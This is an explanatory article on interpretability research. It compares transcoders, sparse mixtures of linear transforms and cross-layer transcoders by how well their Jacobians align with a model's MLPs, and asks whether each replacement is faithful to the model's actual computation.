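Take a layer with two inputs that returns them unchanged, and three replacements that all give the correct output at (1, 1):

| Replacement | Output at (1, 1) | Output at (1.1, 1) | Rows of the Jacobian at (1, 1) | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | (1, 1) | (1.1, 1) | (1, 0), (0, 1) | 1 |
| Datapoint feature | (1, 1) | (1.1, 1.1) | (1, 1), (1, 1) | 0.71 |
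| Inputs swapped | (1, 1) | (1, 1.1) | (0, 1), (1, 0) | 0 |

For the datapoint feature, the products in the numerator add up to 2 and the two square roots are $\sqrt{2}$ and 2, so the alignment is $2/(2\sqrt{2})$, or 0.71.

For training, Olah penalised the squared difference between the Jacobians, $\|J_{\text{MLP}} - J_{\text{TC}}\|_F^2$. Calculating this in full would take a lot of compute. In Gemma 3 4B, for example, an MLP's Jacobian has about 6.6 million entries for every token. Olah estimated the penalty by multiplying both matrices by the same random vector and comparing the results, which gives the same penalty on average, up to a constant factor.

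With this penalty, the transcoder no longer learned the datapoint feature, though its features for the first three coordinates were still slightly rotated. Olah doesn't claim this is the ideal solution. A transcoder could get around the sparsity penalty by learning features with large weights that are barely active, since these add little to that penalty but have a large effect on the Jacobian. Matching the Jacobian exactly may also be undesirable in a real model. If a feature is spread over ten neurons that also represent other things, activating it makes the MLP slightly sensitive to those other things, and a good explanation should leave that sensitivity out.

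### Replacing features with linear transforms

In *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, Anthropic researchers Lindsey, Chen and colleagues (2025) used Jacobian alignment to compare transcoders with another kind of replacement. They report that transcoders broke addition into a lookup table of very specific features, such as one for "6 + 9 = 5 (mod 10)". Other research suggests that language models arrange numbers geometrically, so that simple transformations can do the arithmetic. The lookup table gives the right answers but misses this structure and needs a very large number of features.

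A sparse mixture of linear transforms, or MOLT, computes

$$f(x) = \sum_t \phi(e_t \cdot x - b_t)\,U_t V_t\,x.$$

The function $\phi$ determines whether transform $t$ is active and how strongly. A transcoder feature always writes in the same direction, but an active transform multiplies the input by the matrix $U_t V_t$, so the direction it writes in depends on the input. Each matrix has a low rank, between 32 and 512 in the best version, to limit the number of parameters.

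On the middle layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku, the smallest MOLTs had a better trade-off between squared error and L0 than transcoders trained with 1,024 times as much compute. Lindsey and colleagues warn that poor tuning may have worsened the largest transcoders' results. They compared Jacobians on 18L, the smaller research model from the circuit-tracing work, and found substantially higher alignment for MOLTs at the same L0. Alignment seemed to get worse as transcoders grew but was more stable for MOLTs.

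Part of this advantage arises because L0 counts active units without regard to their rank. A transcoder with ten active features has a Jacobian of rank at most ten, while ten active transforms can have a combined rank of 320 even if all are the smallest size. A MOLT can therefore do much more at the same L0, but this extra capacity also makes it harder to interpret. Lindsey and colleagues found it about as easy to recognise when a transform is active as when a transcoder feature is, but much harder to say what the transform does. In attribution graphs, some transforms had recognisable functions, while many others responded to common words such as "is".

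### Which features match the MLP's Jacobian

Shabalin and Piotrowski applied the measure to existing transcoders and separated the neuron features, which closely match single neurons, from the rest. At layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, a whole transcoder had a Jacobian alignment of about 0.3 with the MLP. The neuron features alone had about the same alignment, and the remaining features had about 0.05. Other layers gave similar results, except that the remaining features aligned better in the last few.

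A sparse replacement can't reach an alignment of 1, so a score of 0.3 isn't necessarily poor. The best possible score depends on how many directions the MLP is sensitive to. If Gemma's MLP were equally sensitive to all 2,560 directions, a transcoder with 47 active features could score at most $\sqrt{47/2560}$, or 0.14. The real limit is higher because the MLP is much more sensitive to some directions than others. A better comparison is with the MLP itself, keeping only its most active neurons. At the same L0 and with no further training, this gave scores 0.1 to 0.2 higher than the transcoders' in the later layers of three Gemma models.

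Neuron features were bound to do well on this test. The MLP's Jacobian is a sum of contributions from its neurons, so a feature that resembles one of those neurons will usually contribute something similar. It's more surprising that the other features add almost nothing. Their alignment is still higher than the 0.0004 or so that random directions in a space this large would typically give, so they aren't completely arbitrary.

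Jacobian alignment can also rank transcoders differently from both reconstruction error and KL divergence. Shabalin and Piotrowski pulled one transcoder's features towards combinations of four neurons. It had worse reconstruction error and KL divergence than an ordinary transcoder, but better Jacobian alignment.

A few components can dominate the score. At many of Gemma's layers, fewer than ten neurons or features lined up with the weights of the normalisation step and would have largely determined the score, so Shabalin and Piotrowski corrected for them.

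### A cross-layer transcoder that skips a step

Olah notes that an ordinary transcoder has limited room to diverge from the model's computation, because it replaces the model one step at a time and must produce the right vector after each step. Similarly, two sorting programs would probably have to use the same method if their memory had to match after every operation. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) has more room to diverge because its early features can write directly to the outputs of later MLPs.

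To test whether CLTs skip steps, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, set a small network's weights by hand. It computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where each input is +1 or −1 and XOR is true when its two inputs differ. The first MLP has four neurons:

$$e = \text{ReLU}(a - b - 1), \quad f = \text{ReLU}(b - a - 1), \quad g = \text{ReLU}(c - d - 1), \quad h = \text{ReLU}(d - c - 1).$$

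If $a$ and $b$ differ, either $e$ or $f$ is 1, and if $c$ and $d$ differ, either $g$ or $h$ is 1. The second MLP has one neuron, $\text{ReLU}(e + f + g + h - 1)$, which is 1 only if both XORs are true.

Lange and colleagues trained a CLT and a set of per-layer transcoders on all 16 possible inputs, and both reconstructed the MLP outputs perfectly. The second per-layer transcoder read the intermediate results $e$ to $h$, as the real MLP does, but the CLT activated no features in the second layer. Eight features in its first layer worked as a lookup table and wrote the final answer directly.

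Comparing outputs on the 16 inputs can't detect this, but changing the intermediate results can. If a researcher sets $e$ through $h$ to zero just before the second MLP reads them, the original network can never answer "true", while the CLT's answer stays the same because it doesn't depend on them.

The two methods can also give different outputs on an unfamiliar input. A single layer can compute the final answer from four features such as $\text{ReLU}(a - b + c - d - 3)$, one for each combination of inputs that makes the expression true. Its output matches the original's on all 16 inputs. But for $a = 1.5$, $b = -1$, $c = 1$ and $d = 1$, the original's final neuron gives 0.5 and the single layer gives 0.

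The CLT uses the shortcut because training barely penalizes extra connections to later layers. TopK doesn't penalize them at all, since it limits only the number of active features. The usual penalty depends on the length of a feature's concatenated decoder vectors. If a feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of nine layers, the concatenated vector has length 3, whereas nine separate features that each write to one layer would have a total length of 9.

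### Signs of skipped steps in language models

In GPT-2 Small, Lange and colleagues found that a CLT often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones. Per-layer transcoders that they trained together in the same way had similar numbers of active features in every layer. In Gemma 2 2B, nearly all the influence on the predicted token came from features in the first two layers of the CLT, while with per-layer transcoders it was spread fairly evenly across layers. The Gemma comparison is less controlled because different groups trained the two kinds of transcoder.

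Zhuo and colleagues saw some of the same pattern in Qwen3-8B-Base. Their Cross-Layer TopK version averages ten active features per layer. It used 13.8 in layer 3, which is easy to reconstruct, and 0.9 in the last layer. But through most of the network it used more features in layers that were harder to reconstruct, so skipping steps isn't the only influence on how many features each layer uses.

Shabalin and Piotrowski found in two other CLTs that the more a feature writes to later layers, the less it resembles any neuron. They take this as preliminary evidence that the cross-layer connections are unfaithful. But a neuron writes only to its own layer's MLP output, so a feature that correctly combined neurons from several layers might not resemble any single neuron either.

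Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) are meant to combine features that repeat across layers, but a repeated feature can be hard to tell from a genuine intermediate step. Given the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders showed a chain of seven Copenhagen features, which the CLT of Ameisen and colleagues reduced to features in the first layer. This made the graph much easier to read. But the per-layer graph also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthening one another over several layers, which the CLT's graph did not show. If the original model does this, the CLT's graph is wrong about how the model computes its answer.

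The choice of transcoder can change the explanation of a prediction. Gemma 2 2B has memorised the MIT software licence and predicts "sell" after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or". In the graph from per-layer transcoders, features for selling combine with features for lists of present-tense verbs. The graph from the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) looks like pure memorisation, with direct links from the first two layers and no counterpart to the verb-list features.

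To check the verb-list features, Lange and colleagues had a language model write 20 prompts containing such lists and used 20 other prompts as controls. The features activated on 11 of the prompts with lists and none of the controls. Suppressing them in the licence text changed the prediction from "sell" to "selling", and suppressing them in an invented licence had a similar effect. These results are good evidence that the features do something general in the model, but they don't settle how Gemma predicts "sell". Lange and colleagues accept that the CLT could be right in this case, and they call the evidence from real models preliminary in their ICML abstract.

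They think the most promising remedy is to penalize each feature separately for every layer it writes to. They haven't tested this, but a commenter who trained CLTs for Qwen 3 with a similar penalty saw little change in how the active features were spread across layers. They also suggest letting each feature write only to the next few layers. This would reduce the compute needed for training, though a feature could still skip steps within that range.

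### When a different computation matters

Olah regards mechanistic faithfulness as essential to interpretability. If a transcoder captures the real mechanisms clumsily, people will have to work harder to understand them, but what they learn will be true. A good behavioural score gives false confidence if the transcoder has captured the wrong mechanisms.

A commenter on Lange and colleagues' post cares about unfaithfulness only when it leads to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs. A co-author replied that two models might multiply every pair of numbers correctly using different computations, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school. Comparing their outputs would not reveal the difference on any input.

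The practical view suits someone who wants to predict the effect of a particular change. If suppressing certain features stops a model from writing about a topic across a varied set of prompts, it may not matter whether the replacement takes the same steps as the model. The practical view also suits exploration. Ameisen and colleagues treat their attribution graphs as hypotheses to test in the original model, so a graph can be useful even if some of its steps are wrong. But the successful interventions are evidence only about the kinds of change that researchers tried. Goodfire's search for damaging combinations shows how much worse a replacement can perform when someone looks for its failures.

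The stricter standard is necessary for claims about how a model reaches its answers, such as whether it calculates a sum or recalls it, or whether its written reasoning reflects its internal computation. A CLT that turns several steps into a lookup table could make calculation look like recall. Claims that a mechanism is absent also need the stricter standard, because the CLT may have skipped a mechanism that the original model uses.

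A match on familiar text is also not enough to predict how a network will behave in new situations. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) compared networks with simplified versions, for example with attention reduced to its most important directions. The simplified versions behaved much like the originals on familiar data but less so on unfamiliar data, such as programming languages absent from training. They often did worse than the originals there, so anyone relying on them would have underestimated how well the originals generalised.

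Agreement on one prompt is even weaker evidence. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) points out that a circuit, a subset of a model's connections, can give the same output as the full model on one input while computing a very different function. Adding more of the model's real connections can worsen the match on that input while bringing the circuit's overall function closer to the model's.

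For the same reason, a poor match doesn't prove that the steps in an explanation are wrong. Gemma's most active neurons are part of the original computation, and in later layers they matched the MLP's Jacobian better than transcoders did. But without correction, they reconstructed the MLP's output less accurately than its mean would. An explanation built from these neurons leaves out too much to account for the whole output, but it may still correctly describe what they do.
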